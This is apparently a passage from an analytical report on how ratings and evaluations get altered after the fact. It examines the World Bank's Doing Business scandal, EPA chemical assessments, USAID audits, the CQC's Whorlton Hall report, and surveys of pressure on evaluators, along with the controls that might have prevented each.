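By 2019 Djankov was a director in DEC and oversaw the Doing Business team. That August the team drafted its list of the countries that had improved most, with Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. In September he told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. According to one manager, his reason was that Jordan was under economic and social strain and nobody would believe the report if Jordan came first.

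He sent a team member to Jordan to check whether its reforms were real, which was reasonable. The employee reported that the data were correct. The team then looked for ways to rank Saudi Arabia above Jordan. On 30 September they gave Saudi Arabia an extra point for its rules on debts and cut the estimated time that companies there spent on value added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax system, so the team had to change the Emirates' data too, although nobody had asked for a better result there.

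Djankov suspected Azerbaijan's government of pressuring the private experts who answered the questionnaires. The team checked the country's data and confirmed the large majority of its reforms, but left out three of them on his instruction. The omission lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points and removed it from the list of top improvers.

Djankov also had a new scoring rule applied early. A topic leader had proposed a new way to score the protection of minority investors, meaning shareholders too small to control a company. The team normally consulted member countries about such changes and introduced them in a later edition. After learning that the new rule would lower Azerbaijan's score, Djankov had it applied in the current edition, a few weeks before publication. It also changed many other countries' scores. The Bank's later managers called the rule technically sound but said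 it had come too late and with too little consultation. Djankov thought it made the report more accurate, but admitted that he might have been wrong not to give notice.

In December 2020 DEC published corrected results. The ranks below come from Udayavani.

| Country | Edition | Data points changed | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 3 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 2 | 62 | 63 |
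| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 3 | 34 | 28 |

Saudi Arabia's rank hardly moved, but Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports that on the corrected data Saudi Arabia would not have been the top improver and Azerbaijan would have been in the top ten. The gain from an alteration depends on which figure people look at. Anyone who checked only the main table for suspicious jumps would have missed Saudi Arabia.

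Azerbaijan is the hardest of the four to judge. Djankov seems to have believed that the reforms were not real, though several employees attributed this to personal animus against the country. If he had left the team's scores on file and given his reason, the change would have been an override, but the auditors found no adequate reason on file.

### What the auditors found

Staff reported the changes in June 2020, almost three years after the first one. The auditors then examined all 112 changes made after the Bank-wide review in three editions. Most had gone through the team's own checks, but none had documented review and approval by DEC's management. For 9 changes (8%), the team had not adequately recorded a reason.

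Those nine were exactly the alterations that staff had reported. This suggests that a missing reason is an excellent warning sign, but the auditors already knew which nine were suspect and may have read those entries more strictly than the rest. Missing reasons would also stop being a useful warning once people learned to enter plausible ones. For China's credit law, the team already had a plausible reason, because experts did disagree.

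The auditors also counted how often a change had skipped part of the three-person review.

| Edition | Changes after the Bank-wide review | Skipped part of the three-person review |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 53 | 6 |
| 2019 | 20 | 0 |
| 2020 | 39 | 4 |
| Total | 112 | 10 |

Four of the nine alterations were among the skipped cases. The other five went through all three reviewers, so the data were wrong even though the trail was complete. The reviewers were part of the team under pressure, so their approvals were not evidence that the data were correct. The team had also become much better at following the procedure. Before the Bank-wide review, 37% of entries in the 2018 edition lacked a full set of approvals. In the 2020 edition only one entry in 2,221 did, yet that edition contained six of the nine alterations.

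The record was still useful for narrowing the search. A check of a random 1% of the 490,000 data points behind the 2018 report would have had about a 3% chance of including any of China's three altered ones. Checking only the changes made after the Bank-wide review would have meant looking at 53. Looking for skipped reviews narrows the search further, because about 44% of alterations skipped the review, compared with about 5% of other changes.

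The database had a lock that stopped edits once the data were ready for the Bank-wide review. But 11 users, including analysts and IT support staff, could lift it for a chosen country, and the system neither recorded this nor notified DEC's management. Some staff could also review the same data in two roles. The last stage of the work took place in spreadsheets, where nobody tracked changes to formulas or locked old versions, and the Bank kept backups for only 90 days.

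The Bank's phones were also a poor record, because it wiped them whenever an employee left or upgraded. The investigators relied on emails, interviews and door-pass logs. Nobody had thought of getting round the door system, because it was not designed to protect ratings. One log shows a Doing Business leader entering her office seven minutes after she left the Bank's main building, where Georgieva had just ruled out Hong Kong. Eleven minutes later the whole team had the new instruction.

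The auditors gave their highest rating, "critical", to the lack of a safe way to speak up rather than to the weak lock. Of the 15 team members they interviewed, 9 said they had been directly or indirectly pressured to manipulate data, and 8 said they had done it. These proportions can't be applied to the whole team of 60, because the eight were the same people who had reported the changes in June 2020, and the auditors had probably sought them out. But the interviews do suggest that few of those who were pressured resisted.

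### Why staff complied

Machen and colleagues found that people who knew the changes were wrong had made them and kept quiet mainly out of fear. In 2017 staff heard that the order came from the top of the Bank, and they did not think they could refuse the president or the chief executive and keep their jobs. In 2019 Djankov told a team meeting that he had connections in the ethics office and would find out if anybody complained. Nearly everyone on the team described him as a bully, and several said they had lost promotions or supervisory duties for crossing him.

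Staff on short contracts were the most vulnerable to pressure. The Bank could decline to renew their contracts, and some would then have lost the right to stay in the United States. The Bank could therefore threaten these staff with the loss of far more than the £30,000 contract in the earlier example.

The team also worked by unwritten rules, so it was hard to say that anyone had broken one. Djankov defended leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms by citing the "Uzbekistan Protocol", a custom of holding back suspect reforms. Some colleagues had never heard of it. One manager remembered the Uzbek case as a joint decision by several senior people, not an order from one director. Staff also insisted that nobody could announce a new scoring method and apply it in the same cycle, but none could produce the rule. A written rule would have given nervous employees something to cite.

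The fourth cause was the money the Bank earned by selling advice to governments. Some of the advice was about how to do better in Doing Business, so a bad rank for a client made the Bank's own product look poor. China became a client after its 2018 result, when senior Bank staff worked with Chinese officials to set up projects aimed at improving its ranking. Saudi Arabia already had a large set of paid contracts. In January 2019 Djankov gave a speech there predicting big gains from the Bank's advice, so a first place would also have proved him right. Members of the team said colleagues from the advisory side lobbied them on behalf of client countries.

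### The proposed controls, tried against the events

Machen and colleagues recommended, among other things, written procedures, tighter control of changes after the Bank-wide review, and regular audits by someone outside the team. They also suggested that the Bank consider keeping rankings inside the team until they were final, publishing the underlying data so that researchers could check the arithmetic, and relying less on short-term contracts. The Bank's managers had already promised the auditors several reforms of their own.

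Keeping the rankings within the Doing Business team would have helped most in 2017. Kim's office learned five days before the report went to the printer that China ranked 85th. Without that information, nobody would have had a ranking to object to.

The managers promised that every late change would need written approval from the team's program manager and the director above, but this would have done little to prevent the changes made in 2017 and 2019. In 2017 DEC's senior director accepted the changes, so he would presumably have signed. In 2019 the department's own director gave the order. The investigators' suggestion that senior management should authorise changes of method has the same weakness in a case like China's, though it would have made it harder for a single director to act alone, as happened over Azerbaijan.

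A better promise was to send every late change back to the whole Bank-wide review list at least two weeks before publication. China's data changed on 19 October, 12 days before the report came out on the 31st, so the team would have had to delay the report or break the rule in front of many colleagues. Those colleagues had received the earlier tables and could have caught the changes by comparing them with the published ones, but the rule would have spared them that work.

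The promised reforms were never properly tested. The World Bank paused the next edition of Doing Business after the reports of June 2020 and ended the publication in September 2021, three months before the last reform was due.

### The denials and the IMF

Georgieva had become head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank's sister institution, in October 2019. She rejected the findings about her the day the Bank released them. She told IMF staff that she had never pressured anyone to manipulate data (Reuters, 2021: *'Not true': IMF chief Georgieva denies pro-China pressure on World Bank report*). A week later, she called the findings "false and spurious" and said that she had stepped in to block the Hong Kong plan (Shalal, 2021: *IMF's Georgieva accuses former World Bank president Kim's office of manipulation*).

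Machen and colleagues say that she did block it, but what happened next is disputed. She denied asking Djankov to get involved, and Djankov denied any role in revising the report. He could not remember the email in which he approved it, and said he had been in London for most of the period. The investigators believed DEC's senior director and the team's leaders instead, because emails showed Djankov working on the changes and door records placed him in the Washington office. Djankov also blamed two senior officials in the Middle East department for the change to Saudi Arabia's data, and they denied it.

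Kim said that his staff might have mistaken his curiosity about China's rank for an order. The investigators found no proof that he had directly ordered a change, but thought his aides were probably doing what they believed he wanted.

The evidence that staff changed the data to reach a chosen rank is very strong. The case against Georgieva personally is weaker, because it rests on her meetings, her thanks and her subordinates' accounts. The investigators quote no message in which she tells anyone to alter a number. Joseph Stiglitz, another former chief economist of the Bank, called their work "a hatchet job", according to Rappler, and said Doing Business staff had told him they felt no pressure from her in 2017. But a chief executive who asks for simulations of a higher rank can make her wishes clear without a written order.

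The IMF's executive board met eight times about the allegations and questioned both Georgieva and the lawyers. In October 2021 it concluded that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and it reaffirmed its full confidence in her. The board's finding on the evidence leaves open whether she did what the investigators describe. Crutsinger and Kurtenbach (2021), in *IMF backs head Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*, quote the US Treasury's view that the investigation had raised legitimate concerns but that, without more direct evidence, there was no basis for a change of leadership.

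WilmerHale was also preparing a second report, on possible staff misconduct, which was to go to the Bank's human resources department rather than its board, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated as World Bank announces rebranding* (2021). Anyone weighing the risk of altering a rating would notice that, among the senior people, Georgieva kept her post, while Kim had resigned and Djankov had left the Bank before the staff came forward.

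The affair prompted the IMF to review its own safeguards. The IMF (2022) judged them generally robust, but found that staff still saw the organisation as too hierarchical and that it needed to address fears of retaliation. It promised to widen the remit of its ombudsperson and mediator to cover allegations of undue influence by management or the board.

### B-READY

The Bank launched a successor, Business Ready or B-READY, in 2024. Its biggest protection is that it gives less weight to an overall rank. It scores each country separately on its regulations, its public services and how efficiently things work in practice. Before the scandal, an independent panel had told the Bank that keeping or dropping the overall ranking was its most important decision about Doing Business, and that dropping it might improve the report in the long run. The managers kept it, as Devex's *Data concerns reopen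 debate over World Bank Doing Business rankings* recounts.

Without one headline number, there is less to gain from a small change to a rating, and a president's aide has no single figure to ask about. But people like rankings and will make their own. Report's *World Bank evaluates Azerbaijan for first time under B-READY* (2025) lists Azerbaijan as 32nd, 40th and 42nd on the three scores, among the 101 economies in the 2025 edition.

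B-READY also relies less on experts. The old index mostly scored the law as written, and the new one adds surveys of thousands of firms about what happens to them in practice. The surveys close only part of the loophole that discredited Doing Business, although Mint's opinion piece *Ease of doing business* (2026) argues that they close it. The team that raised China's score for its credit law used a real disagreement among experts, and a survey average leaves less room for that. If 300 firms answer a question, changing one reply moves the average by only 1/300 of the change in that reply, so someone would have to alter many replies to move the average much. But anyone who can unlock the table can still type over the average as easily as in 2017.

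Whether someone can change ratings after the fact depends on who has permission to change them, whether the system records the changes, and who outside the team sees late ones, and a new questionnaire does not settle these questions. The Bank also still compiles the scores of the governments that own it. When it announced the successor to Doing Business, the Bretton Woods Project complained that the Bank had not dealt with its undemocratic governance. The design of that successor, B-READY, does not change who owns the Bank. The 2026 edition was due in September, and the Bank had planned to extend it to 180 economies.

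## Deleted findings and withheld reports in three public bodies

At the World Bank, staff changed numbers in a table. Many evaluations end instead in a written report, which is easier to change unnoticed because it goes through several drafts and nobody expects the last to match the first. Scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that managers had deleted health hazards from their assessments of new chemicals. Auditors at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) said that their own office had cut criticism from their reports. In England, the CQC never published an inspection report on a hospital where a television crew later filmed apparent abuse of patients.

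### New chemicals at the EPA

A company that wants to make or import a new chemical in the United States must first notify the EPA, which has 90 days to decide whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk. Until 2016 the EPA fully assessed only about a fifth of these chemicals. Congress then required a decision on every one, but the division that assessed the risks got no extra staff.

The evaluators here are the human health assessors, who judge what a chemical could do to people. They often have almost no test data on it, so they reason from a similar chemical that has been tested. Which chemical they choose can decide the result, and the office had no written guidance on how to choose. The company sponsoring the new chemical sees the EPA's tentative conclusion and can keep sending in new information until the two sides agree. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation*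 (2024) cites testimony that an average case goes through two or three such rounds, and that cases move faster when assessors find fewer hazards.

In June 2021 the nonprofit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) filed a complaint for four of the scientists with the EPA's inspector general, who audits and investigates the agency from within. PEER's *EPA Risk Assessments Doctored to Mask Hazards* (2021) accused managers of deleting warnings about cancer and harm to unborn children, rewriting conclusions, and passing assessments to inexperienced colleagues who would agree to drop a hazard. The scientists described these examples to The Intercept (2021).

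| Scientist | What the scientist found | What managers or colleagues reportedly did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Phillips | An ingredient in a cleaning product caused birth defects and miscarriages in rats | Uploaded a new version without these effects | Some information restored, but no warning on the safety data sheet |
| Martin Phillips | Exposure to a chemical would exceed the safe limit more than 15,000 times | Uploaded a new assessment that found a slight risk | New version became final |
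| Sarah Gallagher | A compound resembled PFOA, which poses a cancer risk | Told another scientist to compare it with a less toxic chemical | Risk understated 33-fold, by her estimate |
| Sarah Gallagher | A chemical reduced the weight of rat fetuses | Asked her to record this as an effect on the mothers | She refused |
| William Irwin | A chemical had several hazards | Shouted at him to remove them | He refused, and added that it caused cancer |
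| Elyse Osterweil | Some rats died after a single dose, so she wanted more data | Urged her to look again in case the hazards went away | She refused to call it safe |

Scientists who still controlled the document could refuse a change, though refusing did them some harm. Phillips could not, because somebody else could upload a new version. The day after he and a colleague finished the cleaning-product assessment, a company representative who had once worked in the same EPA division met his supervisor and several colleagues without him. The new version appeared the day after that meeting. He took three months to discover the other replacement. Gallagher had already moved to another office when somebody removed her comparison with PFOA.

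Digital signatures, as described earlier, would have made it plain that these three new versions were not the scientists' own work.

### Missing drafts and missing rules

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023) found that before September 2021 the program's record-keeping applications did not track edits. The EPA had admitted to the National Archives, which oversees federal records, that staff sometimes saved changes over the original file by mistake. PEER alleged that people had overwritten many of the altered assessments and erased comments on them. In a complaint to the Archives, PEER (2021) quoted the EPA's policy, which requires staff to keep any drafts and annotations needed to explain an important decision.

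In March 2022 the government's chief records officer closed the Archives' case after the EPA reported that it still had every draft and final version of the three assessments in question (Brewer, 2022). The EPA said it had checked the drafts against PEER's allegations and found no sign of alteration. This weakens the complaint about those three files. But the EPA was investigating itself, the scientists had complained about dozens of chemicals, and a search of the surviving drafts can easily miss an overwritten one.

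The inspector general's auditors did not examine the contested assessments because the EPA had completed them under older procedures. Their audit shows that someone could have replaced a scientist's text without leaving a trace in the software, but not whether anyone did.

It was also unclear who had authority to change an assessment. In *Press Reports of Alteration of Federal Records*, Ellis (2021), the EPA's records officer, sent the Archives a copy of a letter from PEER explaining the problem. One director oversaw both the scientists who assessed new chemicals and the managers who decided what to do about the risks. She signed the finished assessments after a more senior official had commented on and revised them. For chemicals already on the market, the EPA had put the two jobs in separate divisions.

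The deputy director of the toxics office and its science adviser heavily edited the assessors' drafts. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that neither was in the assessors' chain of command and that nobody ordered the assessors to accept the edits. The toxics office also had no process for recording or resolving scientific disagreements, so drafts went back and forth. If the deputy director had been able to formally overrule an assessor, she would have had to put her name and reasons on file. Without that power, she and the science adviser could get their way only by persuading the assessors, wearing them down or bypassing them.

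A 2020 dispute shows why the missing record matters. An EPA assessor classed a chemical as toxic to reproduction, based on a study of a substance the body makes from it. The assessor distrusted a study of a similar chemical because the testers gave that chemical to animals in peanut oil, which could have hidden its full effect. The deputy director found the choice too cautious, and the company objected. In August the science adviser told the company that the EPA would drop the warning, and the final assessment relied on the peanut-oil study.

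The adviser testified that he disagreed with the assessor about the oil, and he may have been right. But the final assessment did not show that the assessor had reached a different conclusion. The investigators could reconstruct the dispute because emails, an earlier draft and the official notes of calls with the company had survived.

### Retaliation against the scientists

In September 2024 the inspector general issued five reports on whether managers had punished scientists for disagreeing. Three upheld at least some of the allegations, and ProPublica identified the scientists in those cases as Phillips, Gallagher and Irwin. The other two, including one on a scientist who had since resigned (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2024), did not find retaliation.

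In one upheld case, a supervisor lowered a scientist's performance rating partly because of delays caused by "differences of opinion". Managers also moved that scientist out of new-chemicals work after the science adviser objected to a planned posting. In another, described in a second *Report of Investigation* (2024) by the EPA Office of Inspector General, a scientist got a lower rating and no performance award. The supervisor thought the scientist was close to a higher rating but did not expect superiors to support it. The supervisor also claimed that the scientist had been late with other work, but could not document any delays unrelated to the disagreements. Pressure from above had apparently affected the scientist's own rating, too.

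The managers replied that they had judged people on deadlines set by law, and that these assessors were too cautious. Their reply has some merit, since there was a backlog and even assessors who never argued had late cases. The inspector general also rejected several of the scientists' complaints. In one case, a personnel specialist who had never heard of the applicant had turned down an incomplete job application. But arguing with an edit delays a case, so it is hard to tell whether managers were judging assessors for lateness or for disagreeing.

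The complaint also exposed the people who made it. PEER sent it to the head of the chemicals office with the four scientists' names on it. Within minutes she forwarded it to senior staff, and a day later another official sent it to everyone it mentioned. That official wrote that the four deserved protection as whistleblowers but left their names in. According to records that The Intercept (2021) obtained, the employees named in the complaint met to discuss it two days later. Naming evaluators is supposed to strengthen their position because the public knows who they are, but the managers these four had accused learned their names before the public did.

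By October 2021 the EPA had chosen one official system for new-chemicals records and could track and keep edits. It also announced an overhaul of the New Chemicals Division (The Intercept, 2021) and issued guidance on record-keeping and scientific disagreements. But of 52 other guidance documents that the auditors checked in 2022, 48 were neither signed nor final. The EPA accepted all four of the auditors' recommendations, including one to keep the version controls. Those controls should now preserve an original like Phillips's, but they don't protect staff from bad performance reviews.

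### Audits of USAID

The EPA scientists worked in the same toxics office as the managers who edited their drafts. Inspectors general also work inside government agencies, but they have far more separation because they are legally independent in what they audit and report. In October 2014, however, The Washington Post's *Whistleblowers say USAID's IG removed critical details from public reports* reported that the inspector general's office at USAID, which distributes most American foreign aid, had been softening its own audits.

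The newspaper's main example was Egypt. After President Hosni Mubarak was ousted in 2011, USAID hired nonprofit groups that had not registered to work in Egypt to run pro-democracy programs there. Egypt charged 43 of their workers with operating illegally, including 16 Americans, one of them the son of the US transport secretary. In March 2012 it freed the Americans after USAID secretly paid $4.6 million in what the newspaper called "bail" money.

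Two months later the inspector general's office completed a confidential draft audit of the program. The draft was 21 pages long and the published version was nine, according to *USAID Tamped Down Internal Criticism Over Egypt Work*, a summary of the Post's story by the Egyptian outlet Amwal Al Ghad. The published version left out the $4.6 million.

The nine-page audit did not disclose the payment, which was large enough to be an important fact about the program. Shortening an audit doesn't necessarily soften it, because drafts contain errors and repetition that the agency under audit can legitimately point out. A government might also have had diplomatic reasons to keep the payment secret.

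The complaints went beyond Egypt. Eight current auditors and employees, speaking anonymously for fear of retribution, told the Post that the office had struck negative findings from audits between 2011 and 2013, according to Government Executive's *USAID Watchdog Softened Audits, Whistleblowers Tell Post* (2014). The office had moved some findings into confidential "management letters" to senior USAID officials. Auditors routinely use such letters for problems too minor for a public report, which makes them a convenient place to put a major one. Officials who could fix the problem still learn of it, but Congress and the public do not.

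The office's managers issued the audits and had the authority to make these cuts, so no sponsor needed unauthorized access to the files. The office replied that it had confidence in the integrity of its work, staff and managers, and promised to work with other inspectors general and Congress on any concerns. It did not explain why the payment had disappeared from the Egypt audit.

The draft survived and auditors were willing to describe the changes, so the Post's evidence is good on what was removed. It is weaker on who ordered the removals and why, because the Post could not force anyone to hand over emails, as the World Bank's lawyers could with the Bank's staff. A rule requiring each published audit to list the findings removed since the auditors' draft, with a reason for each, would have made much of this clear. Secret matters could have gone into a version for Congress.

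The office may also have been less independent in practice than on paper because it had no permanent head. *New Report of IG Concealment*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put the vacancy at more than three years. An acting head who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who will make the appointment. POGO also listed similar allegations against other inspectors general, so a permanent head may not have been enough to protect the office's independence.

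*USAID watchdog seeks to restore credibility following misconduct allegations* (Tyson, 2014) reports that after the story, members of Congress reacted angrily and the office promised to restore its credibility. The office promised to cooperate but did not commit to a new rule on drafts.

The office's later history shows that an evaluator can also be weakened by firing. In 2025 the inspector general, Paul Martin, issued a critical report on the effects of the government's retreat from foreign aid. The White House fired him the next day, the Daily Herald reported. His office had also drafted a report on Gaza that neither the public nor Congress had received, although Congress had asked for it. Martin's critical report came out unaltered, but his successor would know that he lost his job after issuing it.

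### Whorlton Hall

Whorlton Hall was a 17-bed private hospital in County Durham for people with severe learning disabilities and autism. Barry Stanley-Wilkinson led a CQC inspection there in 2015 and drafted a report rating it Requires Improvement, the second-lowest of the regulator's four ratings. The CQC did not publish the report. Its inspectors returned in 2016, and the next report, about nine months after the first, rated the hospital Good, according to the Teesdale Mercury's *Failings at Whorlton Hall were kept secret, say MPs*.

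In May 2019 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast undercover film that appeared to show staff mistreating patients. Police arrested ten workers, and the hospital closed. Stanley-Wilkinson, who had left the Care Quality Commission (CQC), said publicly that his report had contained warnings. Parliament's human rights committee asked to see the report, and the CQC released the findings before its chief executive gave evidence in June.

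The CQC then commissioned David Noble to review how it had handled the draft and the inspector's complaint. According to the CQC, he concluded that it should have published the report before the 2016 inspection, and that it was wrong again not to publish after an internal investigation. The second decision is harder to excuse because senior people knew by then that an inspector objected, and publishing late would have exposed the regulator's failure as well as the hospital's.

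It is much less certain that publication would have protected patients, partly because a rating of Requires Improvement does not close a hospital. According to BBC News' *Whorlton Hall abuse*, Stanley-Wilkinson, the inspector, called the failure to publish a missed opportunity to prevent abuse. The CQC had argued in 2019 that his draft raised no concerns about abusive practices. Noble, quoted by Patient Safety Learning, said more narrowly that the regulator had missed an opportunity "to record a poorly performing independent mental health institution".

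A separate review by the psychologist Glynis Murphy, published in March 2020, suggested other changes that might have exposed the abuse, such as in-depth interviews with patients and families, cameras, and interviews with short-term staff who had left. As the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *CQC Releases Independent Review into Whorlton Hall by Prof. Glynis Murphy* describes them, these changes affect how inspectors collect evidence, and protecting a finished report would not have brought them about.

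Publication would still have let families and the bodies paying for care see a poor rating followed within a year by a good one, and ask what had improved. Without it, they saw only the Good rating.

The CQC had the authority to withhold the report because it decides what it publishes. The draft survived, and its author said that it existed. The evidence behind it may have been less secure, because Noble's seven recommendations began with the security and availability of inspectors' notes. They also covered the information that inspectors receive about a service and the CQC's quality checks.

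The missing control was a public record that the 2015 inspection had taken place, such as the opening log entry suggested earlier. With that record, the CQC could still have decided the draft was not good enough to publish, but it would have had to say so, as Ofsted did when it took down its report on Queen Emma Primary School.

### Why these cases give no rate

People learn of a case only when somebody finds the change and makes it public. Twelve alterations that come to light in a year could be half of 24 or 1% of 1,200, and there is no way to tell which from the known cases alone.

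The rate of interference at the EPA is unknown. The agency completed 3,830 reviews of new chemicals between June 2016 and November 2022, and the scientists complained of interference in dozens of them. Three dozen would be about 1%, but the complaints came from a handful of assessors describing their own work, and nobody checked the other reviews for changes. The lack of complaints from other staff is weak evidence that their reviews were left alone, since one witness told investigators that a person whom managers had labelled "problematic" was finished. Some of the disputed changes may also have been correct, which would lower the rate.

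Some kinds of change are also more likely to be discovered than others. In all three cases, the people who made the decision did not control every source of evidence: there were a scientist's emails, a draft held by a reporter, and an inspector who had left and could speak freely. These cases do not show that such evidence usually survives. Where managers hold every copy and the evaluator agrees to the change, as in Tirole's model, there may be nothing to find and nobody to complain.

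Noble's review came after a national scandal. A regulator that shelved a critical report on a hospital where nothing terrible later happened would probably never face such a review, even if the decision was just as bad.

The same selection makes it hard to tell from these cases which controls work. Every organisation here lacked some control, but so do many organisations whose ratings nobody has changed. The EPA's software did not track edits to the assessment of any new chemical, disputed or not. Where an audit trail deterred a director from rewriting a rating, there is no case to study. Better records could also make interference look more common, because a system that keeps old versions lets people find changes they would have missed. If complaints about the EPA's assessments had risen after October 2021, that alone would not have shown that managers were interfering more.

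## How often ratings are changed: surveys and statistical traces

The investigations described so far began with a complaint or a scandal, so they cannot show how often ratings are changed. Researchers have tried to estimate this in two ways. Some ask large groups of evaluators whether anyone has pressured them to change a finding. Others compare every rating in an archive with an older copy, the result of a formula or a second opinion.

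### Four surveys of evaluators

*You Want Me to Do WHAT?* (Morris and Clark, 2013) reports on an anonymous questionnaire sent to a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, the professional body for people who judge whether programmes such as job-training schemes have worked. About 37% replied, and Morris's 2009 conference paper on the survey gives the number as 940.

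Of those who replied, 42% said that a key stakeholder had pressed them to misrepresent findings, and 70% of this group had faced such pressure more than once. The stakeholder usually wanted the results to look better than the evaluator thought they were. In nearly 40% of the episodes, the evaluator believed that the stakeholder was knowingly asking for misrepresentation. In the others, the stakeholder may have sincerely thought the evaluator was wrong. Respondents judged that the pressure had led to actual misrepresentation in 16% of episodes. They were least satisfied with the outcome when somebody had changed the report without their consent, a change that digital signatures and audit trails would expose.

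A Swiss survey gave similar results. Pleger and Sager (2016), in *‚Don’t tell me cause it hurts‘*, found that about half of their respondents had experienced pressure, and nine in ten of those more than once. Sager (2019) breaks the answers down further in *Wissensbeschaffung in der Bundesverwaltung*, a set of slides for Swiss federal officials. Of 53 outside evaluators who identified who had pressed them, 46 named the person who had commissioned the evaluation, 20 named other project staff and 11 named their own boss.

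Few Swiss evaluators said they had simply given in. Of 44 outside evaluators who described what happened, 2 had made changes beyond rewording, 6 had refused, 32 had found a compromise and 4 did not know. Of the 5 evaluators who worked inside the organisation they were evaluating, 2 had made changes beyond rewording. Five people are far too few to show that insiders are easier to pressure, though the result is consistent with that.

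In Germany, Stockmann, Meyer and Schenke (*Unabhängigkeit von Evaluationen*, 2011) found in an online survey that sponsors often tried to influence evaluators, usually subtly, and often got the change they wanted.

*Are some countries more prone to pressure evaluators than others?* (Pleger, Sager and colleagues, 2017) compares these three surveys with a British one. The figures below come from Sager's slides.

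| Country | Respondents | Share reporting pressure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 905 | 42% |
| Switzerland | 123 | 50% |
| Germany | 132 | 79% |
| United Kingdom | 173 | 83% |

The British survey asked about several kinds of government involvement rather than about pressure in general. Of its 173 respondents, 30 reported none of three kinds: the department helped to set the research questions, was in touch too much during the project, or asked for substantial changes to the draft. The other 143 are 83% of the total, so the figure in the table almost certainly counts everyone who reported at least one of the three. A department that had only helped to write the questions for research it was paying for would therefore count as applying pressure, which is why the table does not show that British officials pressure evaluators twice as often as American ones.

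### British research commissioned by government

The British survey is the most informative of the four because it followed each project from the research questions to the final report. For *Evaluation under contract*, the LSE GV314 Group (2014), made up of staff and students at the London School of Economics, collected 215 reports that government had commissioned since 2005. They emailed 357 academics who had written such reports or worked on similar evaluations, and 204 (57%) replied. The survey left out researchers at commercial firms because they had ignored the group's early approaches.

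The survey question closest to a post-hoc change was whether the department had asked for "substantial changes" to the findings while the academics were finalising the report, defined as changes that affected the interpretation of the findings or the weight given to them. 46% said the department had asked for none, 33% one or two, and 19% more than two. Of the 89 people whose department had asked, 20% simply made the changes, 74% compromised and 5% refused.

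One researcher described a typical struggle. An official had insisted, against the team's advice, on including a set of figures that he thought would make the programme look better. When they didn't, he wanted them removed from the summary and the main report. The team refused. The department then emailed and called four or five times a day, and the figures were eventually removed from the executive summary.

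Several academics said that a department's research managers often defended findings against colleagues responsible for the policy. Some projects had steering groups that included people who ran the programme, and one researcher found it hard to discuss criticisms openly in front of people whose livelihoods depended on it.

The LSE GV314 Group then checked whether requests for changes went with more favourable reports.

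| What happened to the draft | Reports | Share supporting the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No request for changes | 80 | 46% |
| Request, and the researchers made the changes | 13 | 15% |
| Request, and they compromised | 58 | 52% |
| Request, and they refused | 4 | 50% |

Researchers who did as they were told produced the fewest favourable reports, which the group called puzzling. One explanation is that departments ask for the most changes when a draft is very critical, and the softened version may still be critical. Testing this would require comparing each final report with its own draft, as the reporters did with the USAID audit on Egypt, rather than comparing final reports with one another.

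A much clearer difference appeared earlier, depending on who wrote the research questions. When the researchers wrote them alone, 23% of reports supported the policy, compared with 50% when the department wrote them and 57% when the two sides wrote them together. The group concluded that specifying the research was the most effective way for government to influence the conclusions. That is plausible, although departments may also leave the questions open mostly when they suspect that a policy has gone wrong. If the group is right, a perfect record of ratings and changes to them would miss the most effective kind of influence, because the sponsor exerts it before any rating exists.

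### Why the surveys give no rate of altered ratings

People who have had a bad experience may be more eager to answer a survey about it, or too nervous to answer. In the American survey, 63% of those invited did not reply. If none of them had faced pressure, the true share who had would be about 16%, and if all of them had, it would be about 79%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't show where in that range the true share is. The same calculation for British academics whom a department had asked for substantial changes gives a range of 30% to 73%.

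In *Don't you forget about me*, Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2023) surveyed people who commission evaluations. They wrote to more than 55,000 addresses of possible clients in the United States and to 1,000 members of the American Evaluation Association, but obtained only 62 usable cases, so self-selection was extreme. They called the study exploratory and said that the sample was not representative.

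The American figure also covers a whole career, not one evaluation. Of the 42% of people who had faced pressure, 70% had faced it at least twice. If every respondent had done 15 evaluations, each with the same chance of pressure, a chance of about 3.6% per evaluation would be enough to produce the 42%, but fewer than a quarter of those people would have faced pressure more than once. Pressure must therefore be concentrated on some evaluators, perhaps because they have worked for longer or for worse sponsors. Even a correct average rate per evaluation would be a poor guide to the risk in any particular office.

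Memory affects the answers too. People may forget a polite request to tone down a paragraph but remember a shouting match, even one in which the sponsor was right. *Prone to Pressure* (Social Science Space, 2016), by the researchers who made the four-country comparison, says that pressure is partly a matter of opinion and that evaluators and sponsors probably do not mean the same thing by it. Schmidli and colleagues report that an earlier Swiss survey of clients found that evaluators rarely raised pressure with them and that clients often did not know evaluators felt pressured.

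Schmidli and colleagues describe three questions that Pleger and Sager developed in 2018 to help evaluators tell harmful influence from helpful influence. They ask whether the sponsor is aware of what they are doing, whether the result would lower the quality of the evaluation, and whether it would break scientific standards. The more often the answer is yes, the more harmful the influence. If a sponsor points out that the evaluators used last year's figures, the answers to the second and third questions would be no. The test is useful for someone who has the draft and the sponsor's comments, but it is hard to apply to a survey answer about something that happened years ago.

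American and Swiss evaluators most often suggested preventing pressure through an early agreement about the evaluation's purpose and who would do what. This makes sense if sponsors do not know that they are applying pressure, but it would do little in the cases where American evaluators thought the stakeholder knew exactly what they were asking for.

The answers about giving in are probably the least reliable, since an evaluator who softened a report has reason to call it a compromise. The LSE GV314 Group warned that academics have an interest in appearing to resist pressure even if they do not. Sager's slides report that few Swiss evaluators give in, or at least that few admit it. The Swiss respondents also rated statements about a good evaluator from 1 (disagree) to 6 (agree). Presenting only what one has found, without toning it down or up, averaged 5.0. Fitting the results to the client's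 expectations and needs averaged 2.9, which is only mild disagreement.

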